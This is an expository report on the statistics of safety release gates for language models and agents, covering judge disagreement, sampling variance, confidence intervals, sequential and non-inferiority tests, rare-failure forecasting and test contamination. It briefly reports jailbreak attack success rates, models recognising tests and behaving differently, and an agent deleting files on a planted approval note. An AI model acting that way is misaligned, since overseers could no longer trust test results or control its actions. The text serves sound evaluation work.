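A perfectly consistent judge can still be wrong, and comparing two judges gives some idea of how much is at stake. Larsen had Llama 3.1 70B and Claude 3.5 Haiku label the same 35,005 responses, and they agreed on 89.1%. Most responses were plain refusals, though, so two judges who labelled at random in the same proportions would already agree on about 71%. A statistic called Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

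$$\kappa = \frac{0.891 - 0.712}{1 - 0.712} \approx 0.62$$

On this scale, 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The two judges disagreed most on the responses that matter to a release gate, giving the same label to only 46% of the 7,072 responses that at least one of them considered something other than a refusal. Llama counted 5.6% of all responses as full answers and Claude counted 8.3%, so switching the judge from Llama to Claude between releases would raise the measured unsafe rate by about half.

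Using the same judge for the baseline and the candidate prevents that error, but the judge may be harsher on one model's style than on the other's. In *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness*, Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025) re-examined a comparison between OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 313 harmful requests. By their reading of OpenAI's published chart, an automated judge rated 87.5% of o1's responses safe and 78.9% of Claude's. If the two models were equally safe, a gap that large would arise by chance about 0.4% of the time. Human reviewers rated 92% of o1's responses and 90% of Claude's safe, which means the judge had underrated both models, but Claude by much more. The gap between the human ratings would arise by chance 38% of the time.

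The only way to detect this kind of bias is to compare the judge with people on responses from both models. In *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), human reviewers examined 6,642 responses that one automated judge had flagged as harmful and found only 1,437 of them harmful. Four other judges did little better than chance, on average, on a balanced selection of these responses. The test was hard because it left out the obvious refusals that make up most of a typical suite. These results suggest that a developer should have people check the responses marked unsafe, which are usually few enough to read.

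False positives also accumulate when a gate fails a prompt after any response judged unsafe. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of safe responses, a perfectly safe model has a 63% chance of at least one flag in 100 runs of the same prompt.

### Wording and test set-up

A prompt's exact wording is also a matter of chance, because the suite's author could easily have written it differently. *Prompt Injection Evaluations* (2026) describes small changes to harmful requests sent to GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o. The changes flipped the model's decision to refuse more than 20% of the time for some kinds of harmful text, but they never led either model to comply with requests to write working malicious software.

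Two responses to the same wording can differ, so an experimenter has to run each version several times to show that the wording caused a difference. Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar propose a general method in *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models*. They collect a set of responses to each version and measure how similar the original responses are to one another and to the reworded set. Then they repeatedly shuffle all the responses into two random groups to see how large a difference chance would produce. The method also works for comparing two models. It is not very sensitive. In a demonstration on eight models, with a 5% false-alarm rate, it detected between 2% and 23% of real changes. It also responds to any change in the text, even one that doesn't affect safety, so a gate would do better to compare the rate of unsafe responses to each wording directly.

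Using a single wording of each request for every release reduces noise in the comparison but leaves most of the ways people ask untested. It is better to write several versions of each request and send the same versions to the baseline and the candidate.

The technical set-up around a prompt can matter more than its wording. Beyer and colleagues ran a well-known automated attack, which adds a computer-generated string to a harmful request, against Llama 3.1 8B. They varied details such as the hidden formatting around the user's message and the model's numerical precision. The attack's success rate ranged from 71% to 85% across reasonable configurations, and fell to 47% when they left out the system message, the standing instructions that precede a conversation. In a test on an older Llama model, mishandling one invisible space token cut the success rate from 91% to 63%. A developer who introduced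 that bug between two releases might mistake the drop for a large safety improvement.

There is a right answer for these settings, namely whatever the product uses, so fixing them makes the test better.

### Agents

An agent takes many steps, and a small early difference can change the steps that follow. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) reports ten runs of each of six agent configurations on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks. Single-run scores varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points depending on the run. Even at temperature 0, the standard deviation was above 1.5 points. According to a summary in *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026), the runs diverged within the first few percent of the tokens.

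Scores on individual tasks vary more between runs than averages over 500 tasks do. *SaaS-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on office software, includes an expense-reimbursement task that each agent attempted three times. A Qwen model scored 0.80 on one attempt and 0.10 on another, while Google's Gemini scored 0.10 twice and then 0.70. A third model, Doubao, scored 0.10 every time, which looks more like a consistent fault than bad luck.

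In *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026), differences between configurations accounted for 46.1% of the variation in scores, and differences between repeated runs of the same configuration accounted for the other 53.9%. Averaging five runs of each configuration would divide the run-to-run variation by five and raise the configurations' share to about 81%. Comparing a release candidate with its baseline could well be harder, because the two are often more alike than these configurations were.

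These three sets of results concern success at ordinary tasks, but they also matter for safety. In *Agents Are Systems, Not Models*, 42% of task-configuration combinations finished in some runs and not in others. If an agent starts a harmful task and then gets stuck, a judge that looks only at the outcome will label the run safe. A more capable candidate that finishes more often could then look less safe, even if it attempts harmful tasks just as often. Recording both whether the agent attempted the task and whether it succeeded would distinguish a change in capability from a change in how often the agent attempts harm.

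Part of the variation comes from outside the model. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025) lists ambiguous tasks, tool errors, slow responses, time limits and the scoring program among the sources. Repeating the whole test mixes these together. To isolate the environment, an experimenter can record one run's actions and replay them in fresh copies of it. If the outcome changes, the model isn't the cause. Restoring the environment to the same state before each run improves the test when the variation is an artifact of the test machine. But real websites are sometimes slow, and an agent might skip a confirmation step when a site doesn't load. The results of a suite that always runs on a perfect copy would vary less, but they would never show that failure.

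### From small open models to frontier models

Most of the controlled measurements of refusals come from small open models, because researchers can run them cheaply and control the software. None of these experiments repeats Larsen's design on a current frontier model, so the figure of 18% to 28% should not be applied to current frontier models.

The same causes apply to large models. Large models also produce text by sampling tokens, and Thinking Machines found the batch effect in a model with 235 billion parameters. The tests on GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o show that wording can change the decisions of large commercial models, and Broadwater found some failures under repeated sampling in all four models, including GPT-4o. The size of each effect is much harder to predict. Even among Larsen's four models, the flip rate at temperature 0 varied by a factor of more than two, and a model's refusal rate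 did not predict it well. Kadadekar found no detectable link between the type of safety training and sensitivity to batch size. The best predictor of how often a model's safety labels changed between batch sizes was how often its text changed at all, with a correlation of 0.91.

A developer can measure this variation on the model being tested. Running the suite twice on the unmodified baseline, with the product's settings and the usual judge, shows how much the results vary when nothing has changed. Having the judge label one set of those responses again shows how much of the variation comes from the judge.

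## Statistical theory of how many runs a release decision needs

A developer who knows how much a model's results vary can use statistical theory to calculate how many responses a release decision needs. The simplest calculations assume that responses are independent, like coin tosses, but in real tests they often are not.

### When every response is safe

Suppose a model gives 300 responses, all of them safe. If its true unsafe rate were 1%, the chance of this result would be $0.99^{300}$, or 4.9%, and at higher rates it would be smaller. The developer can therefore rule out rates above 1% with 95% confidence, but can't rule out 0.9%.

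After $n$ safe responses in a row, the highest rate that the developer can't rule out solves $(1-p)^n = 0.05$, which gives

$$p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very nearly −3. Thirty clean responses allow a rate of about 10%, and 3,000 allow 0.1%. A product that handles a million similar requests a day could pass a test of 3,000 responses without one failure and still give a thousand unsafe responses a day.

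The textbook formula for a confidence interval breaks down here. It takes the observed rate $\hat p$ and adds and subtracts 1.96 standard errors (a standard error is the typical distance between an estimate and the truth):

$$\hat p \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}}$$

When there are no failures, $\hat p$ and the standard error are both zero, so the formula gives an interval from 0% to 0%. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated thousands of small tests and found that these "95%" intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time with 100 questions. Their simulated models had true rates spread evenly between 0 and 1, whereas safety suites mostly measure rates near zero, where the formula does much worse. If the true unsafe rate is 1%, 100 responses will include no failures 37% of the time, and the interval will then miss the true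 rate.

### Three verdicts

The Wilson interval avoids this problem. For each possible true rate $p$, it uses the standard error that a model with that rate would have, and keeps the rate if the observed result lies within $z$ of those standard errors. Solving for the two ends gives

$$\frac{x + z^2/2 \;\pm\; z\sqrt{x\,(1-x/n) + z^2/4}}{n+z^2}$$

where $x$ is the number of unsafe responses out of $n$, and $z = 1.96$ for 95% confidence. Bowyer and colleagues found that it had close to the right coverage even in small samples.

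Bhardwaj (2026), in *AgentAssay*, a framework for regression tests of AI agents published in March 2026, uses this interval to give one of three verdicts. In terms of unsafe rates, the model passes if the whole interval lies at or below the threshold and fails if the whole interval lies above it. Otherwise the result is inconclusive. With a threshold of 1%, the verdicts look like this:

| Unsafe responses | Wilson interval | Verdict |
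|---|---|---|
| 0 of 300 | 0% to 1.26% | Inconclusive |
| 5 of 1,000 | 0.21% to 1.17% | Inconclusive |
| 10 of 2,000 | 0.27% to 0.92% | Pass |
| 20 of 1,000 | 1.30% to 3.07% | Fail |
| 95 of 10,000 | 0.78% to 1.16% | Inconclusive |

The upper end for 300 clean responses is 1.26% rather than 1% because the Wilson interval allows for error in both directions. A model that produces no unsafe responses needs 381 clean responses to pass. The last row shows the candidate from the first section, which a gate based only on the observed rate of 0.95% would have released.

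AgentAssay's gate allows a release on a pass, blocks it on a fail and sends inconclusive results to a person. Including an "inconclusive" verdict removes an incentive to test less, because a small test now tends to end in that verdict rather than a pass.

### Comparing two versions

A comparison needs more responses than a threshold, because both rates are uncertain. Suppose the baseline is unsafe at rate $p_b$ and the candidate at rate $p_c$, with $n$ responses from each. The standard error of the difference is

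$$\sqrt{\frac{p_b(1-p_b)+p_c(1-p_c)}{n}}$$

A gate that blocks when the observed difference exceeds 1.645 standard errors raises a false alarm 5% of the time. To detect a true difference $\delta$ 90% of the time, the gate needs $\delta$ to lie another 1.28 standard errors above that line. Setting $\delta$ equal to 2.93 standard errors and solving for $n$ gives

$$n = \frac{(1.645+1.28)^2\,[p_b(1-p_b)+p_c(1-p_c)]}{\delta^2}$$

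| Baseline rate | Candidate rate | Responses needed from each version |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 20% | 214 |
| 1% | 5% | 307 |
| 1% | 2% | 2,530 |
| 0.8% | 1.2% | 10,600 |
| 0.1% | 0.2% | 25,600 |
| 1% | 1.1% | 178,000 |

Halving the difference in failure rates that a test must detect roughly quadruples the number of responses it needs. A doubling of the failure rate is also harder to detect when the starting rate is low, because there are fewer failures to count.

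AgentAssay uses this formula but declares a regression only if the difference is statistically significant *and* the observed drop is at least $\delta$. This second condition keeps the gate from blocking releases over trivial changes, but it also lowers the power. If the true drop is exactly $\delta$, the observed drop will be smaller than $\delta$ about half the time, so the gate catches about 50% of such regressions, not the 90% that Bhardwaj states. With 2,530 responses from each version and $\delta$ set to one percentage point, the true drop has to be about one and a half points before power reaches 90%. A developer who wants this second condition should set its threshold well below the smallest regression worth catching.

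A Bayesian calculation gives the probability that the candidate is worse, given the data. Bowyer and colleagues recommend this approach for small samples. If the developer initially treats all unsafe rates as equally likely, the first section's results (80 unsafe responses in 10,000 for the baseline and 95 for the candidate) give a probability of about 87%. That is easier to interpret than "no significant difference", though the developer still has to decide how high a probability should block a release.

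### More prompts or more repeats

A developer who can afford 10,000 responses could send 10,000 prompts once each or 1,000 prompts ten times each. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, an early statistical guide to testing language models, separated two sources of variation that bear on this choice. Prompts differ in how often the model fails on them (between-prompt variance, $V_b$), and responses to the same prompt differ from one another (within-prompt variance, $V_w$). With $n$ prompts and $K$ responses to each, the variance of the average is

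$$\frac{V_b}{n}+\frac{V_w}{nK}$$

Repeats shrink only the second term.

Suppose a model fails 20% of the time on 5% of possible prompts and never fails on the rest, for an overall unsafe rate of 1%. Then $V_b = 0.0019$ and $V_w = 0.008$.

| Design | Total responses | Standard error, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 prompts once | 1,000 | 0.31 |
| 1,000 prompts 10 times | 10,000 | 0.16 |
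| 1,000 prompts 100 times | 100,000 | 0.14 |
| 10,000 prompts once | 10,000 | 0.10 |

The first ten repeats help a good deal, but the next ninety barely help. The 10,000 responses in the second row are worth only about 3,700 independent ones, because the 1,000 prompts may by chance include too many or too few vulnerable ones, and repeating them can't correct that. If the developer only wants to know how the model behaves on these exact prompts, the first term drops out and repeats are as good as new prompts. The first term still matters for a release decision because users will send prompts that aren't in the suite.

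Miller also warns against lowering the temperature to get steadier results. Suppose a model's chance of answering "true" is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across a set of true-or-false questions. At temperature 0, each chance becomes 0 or 1. The within-question variance disappears, but the between-question variance triples, from 1/12 to 1/4. The total variance is the same as for one answer per question at the original temperature, but repeated runs can no longer reduce any of it.

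### Pairing

A developer can reduce the between-prompt variation by sending the same prompts to both versions and analysing the difference on each one. Difficult prompts then affect both versions, and much of their effect cancels out. In Miller's notation, pairing subtracts twice the covariance of the two versions' prompt-level rates:

$$\frac{V_{b,A}+V_{b,B}-2\,\mathrm{Cov}(x_A,x_B)}{n}+\frac{V_{w,A}+V_{w,B}}{nK}$$

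Here $x_A$ and $x_B$ are the rates at which versions A and B fail on a given prompt.

Suppose the candidate fails on the same vulnerable 5% of prompts as the baseline, but 40% of the time instead of 20%. Its overall rate is then 2% instead of 1%. For 90% power and 5% false alarms, each version needs this many prompts:

| | One response per prompt | Ten responses per prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Different prompts for each version | 2,530 | 985 |
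| Same prompts for both versions | 1,880 | 334 |

With one response per prompt, pairing reduces the number of prompts needed by only a quarter, because most of the noise is within prompts. With ten responses, the reduction is two thirds. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites Wang (2025), who also found that pairing could make a comparison several times more powerful. The gain depends on both versions tending to fail on the same prompts. If the new training fixes the old weak spots and creates others, pairing may not help at all.

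With one response per prompt from each version, the exact McNemar test is a simple way to analyse the pairs. It uses only the prompts on which the two versions got different labels. Labels can differ even if the model is unchanged, so the test measures whether they change more often in one direction than chance would explain. If the candidate alone was unsafe on 12 prompts and the baseline alone on 3, the one-sided p-value is the chance of getting at least 12 heads in 15 fair coin tosses. This is 1.8%, which is reasonable evidence of a regression. *When LLMs get significantly worse* (2026) recommends a one-sided version of this test for detecting small losses in accuracy.

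### Where independence fails

Many suites contain several versions of the same request, such as paraphrases or translations. If a model refuses one version, it will probably refuse the others, so five versions give less information than five unrelated requests. When each group contains $m$ prompts and the correlation between results within a group is $\rho$, the variance of the average is larger by a factor of

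$$1+(m-1)\rho$$

For 200 requests in five wordings each, with a correlation of 0.5, the factor is 3, so the 1,000 prompts give about as much information as 333 independent ones.

Miller measured this effect by computing standard errors with and without an adjustment for groups. On DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, the adjusted standard error was 3.05 times as large. It was 1.88 times as large on a set of mathematics problems translated into several languages, but only 1.10 times as large on another reading test. Underestimated standard errors seem to be common. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* cites a finding by Messing (2026) that the standard errors from typical language-model tests are 40% to 60% too small. To avoid this, the paper estimates uncertainty by resampling whole questions, each with all its paraphrases.

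Repeated runs of an agent on the same task also form a group. *Stateful CARS* (2026) describes 90 paired runs on only 15 tasks and treats the task as the unit of analysis. Two variants of one configuration changed the average reward by −0.133 and +0.133, which suggests that 15 tasks were too few for a firm conclusion. The usual adjustment for groups is also unreliable on so little data. In Bowyer and colleagues' simulations of small grouped tests, only a Bayesian model that included the groups gave intervals with the right coverage at every sample size.

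Even repeated responses to one prompt may not be independent. Broadwater warns that responses can share server state, and that error bars that ignore this may be too narrow. Bhardwaj adds that a provider may cache a response and return it again, or update the model during the test. In the worst case, 300 safe responses are 300 copies of one cached response and provide no more evidence than a single run. It helps to turn off caching, mix baseline and candidate runs in random order, and spread them over several sessions. If results differ between sessions by more than chance explains, the developer should treat each session as a group.

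### Many tests at once

A suite may contain 200 separate tests, each with its own verdict. If each fails a sound model 1% of the time, and the gate blocks on any failure, the chance of a false alarm is

$$1-0.99^{200} = 87\%$$

The Holm correction, which AgentAssay applies, limits the chance of any false alarm across the suite. For each test, the developer computes a *p-value*, the probability of a result at least this bad if the candidate were no less safe. To limit the chance of any false alarm to 5% across $m$ tests, the test with the smallest p-value counts as a regression only if that value is at most $0.05/m$. If it is, the limit for the next smallest is $0.05/(m-1)$, and so on until a p-value exceeds its limit. With 200 tests, the first limit is 0.025%.

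This strictness greatly reduces power. A test with 2,530 responses from each version detects a rise from 1% to 2% with 90% power at the ordinary 5% limit, but with only about 29% power at 0.025%. Restoring 90% power takes about 6,700 responses from each version for every test. For a gate that blocks on any regression, Holm's method has no more power than the older Bonferroni correction, which holds every p-value to $0.05/m$, because under both methods the gate blocks exactly when the smallest p-value is at most $0.05/m$. Holm's method is more powerful only for identifying further regressions after the first.

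Using a moderate limit and then retesting whatever fails on fresh responses requires fewer responses overall. With a limit of 1% at each stage, a sound model fails both stages of a given test once in 10,000 times, so 200 tests produce a false alarm 2% of the time. If each stage has 90% power, the gate detects 81% of regressions of the chosen size. Each stage needs about 3,840 responses per test from each version, but the second stage covers only the few tests that failed the first. This differs from rerunning until something passes, because the developer fixes the size of the second test in advance and designs it to have high power.

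### Stopping early

Rejecting an obviously bad candidate shouldn't take thousands of responses. But a developer can't run an ordinary significance test after each batch and stop when the result becomes significant, because each test is another chance of a false alarm. Testing five times at a two-sided 5% level raises the overall false-alarm rate to about 14%.

Wald's sequential probability ratio test, from the 1940s, allows a look after every response. Suppose a safe rate of 99% is acceptable and 98% is not. The test keeps a running ratio of how probable the results would be at 98% to how probable they would be at 99%. The ratio starts at 1. A safe response multiplies it by 0.98/0.99, which lowers it by about 1%, and an unsafe response multiplies it by 0.02/0.01, which doubles it. For 5% false blocks ($\alpha$) and 10% false passes ($\beta$), the limits are

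$$\text{pass at } \frac{\beta}{1-\alpha} = 0.105, \qquad \text{block at } \frac{1-\beta}{\alpha} = 18$$

The model passes after about 222 safe responses in a row, which bring the ratio down to 0.105. Each unsafe response doubles the ratio, and it takes about 68 more safe responses to undo that. The test blocks the model if five of the first 61 responses are unsafe.

| True unsafe rate | Average responses before a decision |
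|---|---|
| 1% | 640 |
| About 1.4% | 925 |
| 2% | 610 |

A fixed-size test with the same error rates needs about 1,180 responses, so the sequential test saves nearly half when the model's true rate is either of the two rates. It takes longest when the true rate lies between them, and a single test can run well past 1,180 responses.

If a safety suite starts with 222 easy prompts, the model can pass before it reaches the difficult ones, so the developer has to shuffle the prompts or run a separate sequential test for each important category. The test also compares the candidate with a fixed rate, so the developer has to know the baseline's rate accurately before testing.

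### AgentAssay's experiments

Bhardwaj tested AgentAssay on five language models and three kinds of agent (shopping, customer support and programming), with 7,605 runs for $227. Besides the sequential test, the experiments used *behavioural fingerprints*. A fingerprint summarises a run in 14 numbers, such as how often the agent used each tool, how many steps it took, how long its answer was and what it cost. Hotelling's $T^2$ test then compares the average fingerprints of the two versions:

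$$T^2 = \frac{n_b n_c}{n_b+n_c}\,(\bar f_b-\bar f_c)^{\top} S^{-1} (\bar f_b-\bar f_c)$$

Here $\bar f_b$ and $\bar f_c$ are the averages, $n_b$ and $n_c$ are the numbers of runs, and $S$ describes how much fingerprints ordinarily vary. A large $T^2$ means the averages differ by more than ordinary variation would explain.

| Method | Average new runs | Reported power |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed number of pass/fail runs | 100 | 0% |
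| Sequential pass/fail test | 22 | 0% |
| Sequential test with fingerprints | 20.3 | 86% |
| Full system, using stored runs | 0 | 94% |

Bhardwaj's experiments don't support the conclusion that fingerprints detect changes which pass/fail tests completely miss. Pass rates stayed at 100% throughout, and Bhardwaj had not planted any regression. The pass/fail tests correctly showed no drop, and a power figure for them is meaningless because there was no drop to detect.

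The 86% is just as hard to interpret. The fingerprint test often reported a difference, but without a known change, we can't tell whether these reports were real discoveries, harmless variations in style or false alarms. The general-purpose test that Rauba and colleagues proposed was tried on known changes and missed most of them. Bhardwaj's experiments with injected regressions were still in preparation at publication.

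The savings also come from an unusually easy case. Every run passed, so the ratio followed the same path and the sequential test stopped after 22 runs every time. The test would take longer for a model that sometimes fails. In one worked example, Bhardwaj expects it to need 34 runs for an agent whose pass rate has fallen from 90% to 80%, but the paper's formula gives about 54. The full system's zero cost comes from analysing stored runs, and Bhardwaj acknowledges that checking a new version for regressions requires new runs of that version.

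A changed fingerprint could still be a reason to investigate. An agent that suddenly takes twice as many steps, or starts using a tool it used to avoid, deserves attention even if every task still passes. But the change alone is weak grounds for blocking a release, because most updates are supposed to change behaviour.

### Who has to prove what

A release gate can pass a candidate unless the data show a statistically significant drop in safety. It can instead use a *non-inferiority test*, which requires evidence that the candidate isn't worse by more than a set margin. The developer chooses this margin, the largest acceptable drop, in advance.

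The table assumes a baseline with a 1% unsafe rate and a margin of one percentage point. It shows roughly how often each rule passes an equally safe candidate and one whose unsafe rate has doubled to 2%.

| Responses from each version | Rule | Passes a candidate at 1% | Passes a candidate at 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | No significant drop | 95% | 42% |
| 1,000 | Non-inferiority | 73% | 5% |
| 2,530 | No significant drop | 95% | 10% |
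| 2,530 | Non-inferiority | 97% | 5% |

With plenty of data, the two rules give nearly the same decisions. With less data, the first rule passes more bad candidates and the second blocks more good ones, so cutting the testing budget makes it easier to get a release approved under the first rule and harder under the second.

Zhang, Wu and Qian (2026), in *Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and Incumbent Fallback*, simulated a candidate that had improved in 31 of 32 categories but worsened in the last by 2.2 percentage points, just over the tolerance of 2. With 512 examples in each category, a rule that blocked release only if it found significant harm released the candidate in 99.7% of trials, while a non-inferiority test released it in 2.6%. The first rule released it less often, in 92.7% of trials, when there was only one category, because correcting for 32 tests meant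 that each test needed stronger evidence of harm. No test of that size could have reliably identified a regression so close to the tolerance, and when the evidence was inadequate, the first rule released the candidate and the non-inferiority test blocked it.

Non-inferiority tests need no such correction if the candidate has to pass all of them. A candidate that is unacceptable in some category can get through only by passing the test for that category, which happens at most 5% of the time however many other tests there are. But adding tests makes a good candidate more likely to be rejected. If a sound model has a 90% chance of passing each of 32 independent tests, it passes them all only 3% of the time. In a small experiment with real image classifiers, Zhang and colleagues had 35 to 37 test examples per category and a tolerance of three points, and their gate rejected every candidate.

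The choice of margin is a judgement about harm, and the developer should make it before seeing any results. *DETECT-3B-Omni is Agnostic of Content and Demographics* (2026) describes a medical trial of lower antibiotic doses for children with pneumonia, which accepted a margin of eight percentage points. For a model with a 1% unsafe rate, that margin would allow the rate to rise to 9%. A margin of half a percentage point is more sensible, but giving an equally safe candidate a 90% chance of passing then takes about 6,800 responses from each version. Declines within the margin can also add up over successive releases, so Zhang and colleagues suggest comparing each candidate with a fixed reference version or setting a total budget for decline. Their guarantee covers a single attempt, so it no longer holds if a developer resubmits candidates until one passes.

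The first rule keeps false alarms at a known rate however small the test, so it suits frequent checks during development and the many tests in a suite that are too small to ever show non-inferiority. Blocking a release can also do harm if the candidate fixes a serious fault in the baseline. AgentAssay takes a middle course by passing a candidate with no significant drop only if the test had adequate power. For a final release decision, though, the non-inferiority test is better in the few categories where a regression would do the most damage, because a developer can't pass it by collecting too little data.

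### Failures too rare to observe

Some failures matter even at a rate of one in a million, and by the rule of three it takes three million clean responses to rule out that rate. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) used about 700,000 sampled responses. If no new type of failure appeared ten or more times, its rule was to conclude that none occurred at a rate above 0.00286% (about one in 35,000). A failure at that rate would appear 20 times on average and fewer than ten times only about 0.5% of the time. With up to ten new types, the chance of missing at least one rises to about 5%. The conclusion also assumes that the search recognises every new type that appears at least ten times.

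Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, tried to extrapolate from smaller tests. Instead of recording only whether a query produced a bad response, they estimated the *probability* that it would. For a specific harmful sentence, they could calculate this directly from the model's token probabilities without waiting for the sentence to appear. Let $Q(n)$ be the probability that only one query in $n$ exceeds. They found that the highest probabilities approximately followed

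$$-\ln Q(n) = c\,n^{-k}$$

where $c$ and $k$ are constants that they fitted to the ten highest values in the test.

Suppose the worst query in a hundred has a one-in-a-million chance, $Q$, of producing the harmful response, and the worst in a thousand has a chance of one in 10,000. Then $-\ln Q$ falls by a third, from 13.8 to 9.2. If it falls by another third with each further tenfold increase in queries, the worst query in 10,000 has a chance of about one in 460, and the worst in 100,000 about one in 60. A test of 1,000 queries with one response each would almost certainly have produced no harmful responses.

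Jones and colleagues tested their method on requests for instructions to make dangerous chemical and biological substances, using several Claude models from 2024. When they used 900 queries to forecast the probability for the worst of 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value in 86% of cases. Over a wider range of test sizes, this fell to 72%, and 34% of forecasts were too low, which is the more dangerous error. A simpler method, which fitted a curve to all the queries instead of just the worst ones, gave forecasts that were too low 72% of the time.

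A forecast accurate to within a factor of ten is too imprecise to compare a baseline and a candidate with similar rates, but a developer can use it to judge whether a failure absent from the test will probably appear after release. The largest forecasts covered about a thousand times as many queries as the test, while a popular product may receive millions of times as many. The method also assumes that future queries resemble the test queries. Attackers change their approach when an old one stops working, and a fit to ten test queries contains no information about kinds of request that were not in the test.

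## Evidence on leaked, overused and recognised tests

The calculations in the previous section assume that a model behaves in the test as it would with users. Contamination breaks this assumption in four main ways. One test can leave something behind that changes the result of the next. Test prompts can get into the training data. A developer can use the same suite to choose among many candidates. A model can also recognise a test and behave differently. A remedy for one of these problems usually does not fix the others.

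### State left by an earlier test

Leftover state is a common cause of flaky tests in ordinary software. In *An Empirical Study of Flaky Tests in Python*, Gruber, Lukasczyk and colleagues (2021) ran the tests in 22,352 open-source projects 400 times and found 7,571 flaky ones. In 59% of these, the result depended on which other tests had run before. Some were *victims* of a *polluter*, an earlier test that changed a shared setting and didn't change it back. Others were *brittle*, meaning they passed only if an earlier test had set something up, such as a database connection.

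Running the tests in a fixed order makes the results repeatable, but the dependence remains and can surface when someone adds or removes a test. *Reduction of Test Re-runs by Prioritizing Potential Order Dependent Flaky Tests* (2025) also describes *cleaners*, tests that happen to restore the shared state when they run between a polluter and its victim. Deleting a cleaner may make an unrelated test start to fail.

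AI agents can leave behind new files, installed packages, logs, edited code and cached results. *AlphaDiana* (2026), which describes a system for testing agents, notes that any of these can make later results depend on the order of the tasks. Suppose an agent finishes one task by saving a note that the user has approved deleting old files, and the next task tests whether the agent asks before it deletes anything. The agent finds the note and deletes files without asking, so the judge labels the run unsafe, although on a clean machine the agent would have asked. The opposite error is possible if an earlier task leaves a warning that makes the agent more careful than usual. Carry-over occurred in a 2026 cybersecurity test by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), whose *Incident Report* describes later agents finding and using material that an earlier agent had left.

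In *When Is an Agent Evaluation Over?*, Casheekar and Tangirala (2026) replayed fixed actions without a model to isolate how one run can change the next run's score. Run A sent a web service a request to store a value and then ended. Run B started with fresh task files but used the same service. A's request changed B's score in 150 of 200 pairs, which were all the pairs where the service took 25 to 250 milliseconds to store the value. In the other 50, the service stored the value at once, and B's set-up then overwrote it. The researchers chose these delays, so the result doesn't measure how often real suites have this problem.

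If the developer resets the service while A's request is still pending, the request arrives afterwards and undoes the reset. Casheekar and Tangirala prevented this by waiting for the request to finish, then resetting the service and checking that the reset had worked. Giving each run its own storage on the service worked equally well. They also reviewed the public documentation of ten agent tests. For eight, it was clear what was reset or deliberately kept, but for six there was no mention of what happened to unfinished operations, and for only three was there clear evidence that one run could not affect another.

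*Who Grades the Agent?* (2026) describes a more thorough approach for coding tests. The system prepares the environment once, saves a snapshot, gives each test case its own copy and destroys the copy afterwards. This prevents anything stored inside the environment from carrying over between tests, but it can't reset a public website or an outside account. It is also the wrong choice if the product is an assistant that remembers earlier sessions, because the carry-over is part of what users get. The developer should then treat a whole sequence of sessions as one observation. Shuffling the order of the tests is an easy way to check any of these arrangements. If results change with the order by more than chance explains, something is still carrying over between tests.

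### Test prompts in the training data

Public test prompts can enter a model's training data when a developer collects text from the web. *The Scales of Justitia* (2025), a survey of safety tests, warns that safety prompts can also end up in the data developers use to train models to behave well. A developer who needs examples of harmful requests to refuse may well take them directly from the public collections that supply the tests. This training may make the model somewhat safer in general, but it will probably improve its responses to those prompts more than to others, so the test exaggerates the gain in safety.

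The largest reported gap in accuracy between public and new prompts is for guard models, which screen requests for a chat model. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) tested ten guard models on 1,300 prompts from public collections and 145 newly written ones. Alibaba's Qwen3Guard-8B classified 91.0% of the public prompts correctly but only 33.8% of the new ones. All ten models did worse on the new prompts, although one of IBM's models did so by only 6.5 percentage points.

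Young suggests that leaked training data may be responsible, but the two sets differ in other ways. About 500 of the public prompts were harmless, compared with ten of the new ones. A guard model that let everything through would therefore score 38% on the public set and 7% on the new set without having been trained on either. Many of the new harmful prompts were also disguised as business or research requests, which may be harder to recognise. The experiment is good evidence that results on public prompts can be a poor guide to results on other prompts, but it can't show how much of the gap comes from leakage.

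To measure leakage, a developer needs two sets of prompts that differ only in whether the model could have trained on them. The developer can have the same people write all the prompts to the same instructions, then pick half at random to keep secret. *AILuminate* (2025) describes a similar arrangement in the safety benchmark run by MLCommons, an industry consortium. The benchmark has a practice set and an official set of the same design, each with 12,000 prompts. MLCommons publishes a tenth of the practice set, supplies the rest on request and keeps the official set confidential. A model that does much better on the practice set has probably adapted to it.

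Small amounts of leakage are hard to detect even with this design. Distinguishing an unsafe rate of 1% on practice prompts from 2% on official ones takes about 2,530 responses to each set, by the formula in the previous section. AILuminate has 1,000 prompts per set in each hazard category. With one response per prompt, a developer would miss a gap of that size in a single category about four times in ten.

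Authors who publish their tests often include a *canary string*, a long random sequence of characters that appears nowhere else. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) lists it among the usual defences against contamination. Developers can search their training data for the string and discard any document that contains it. If a finished model can reproduce the string, it was evidently trained on such a document.

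The method depends on developers running the search and on everyone who copies the prompts also copying the string. It doesn't catch a translation or paraphrase on another website. Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato (2026), in *Benchmark Contamination*, cite an experiment in which a 13-billion-parameter model matched GPT-4's scores after training on reworded test questions. Filters that look for matching sequences of words had missed the rewordings.

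### What a hidden test set leaves open

A hidden test set prevents direct leakage only while it stays hidden. Keeping it hidden can be difficult, because anyone who tests a model through a company's servers sends the prompts to that company. For a developer's own suite, the main risk is that the people who train the model will read the prompts it failed and add them, or close copies, to the next round of training.

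Angulo and colleagues argue that even a perfectly hidden test set closes only one of five routes by which a model can get information about a test. The model may still have trained on the published material used to write the questions, learned about an event the test asks it to predict, or learned a pattern the questions share. An agent may also find the answer while the test is running.

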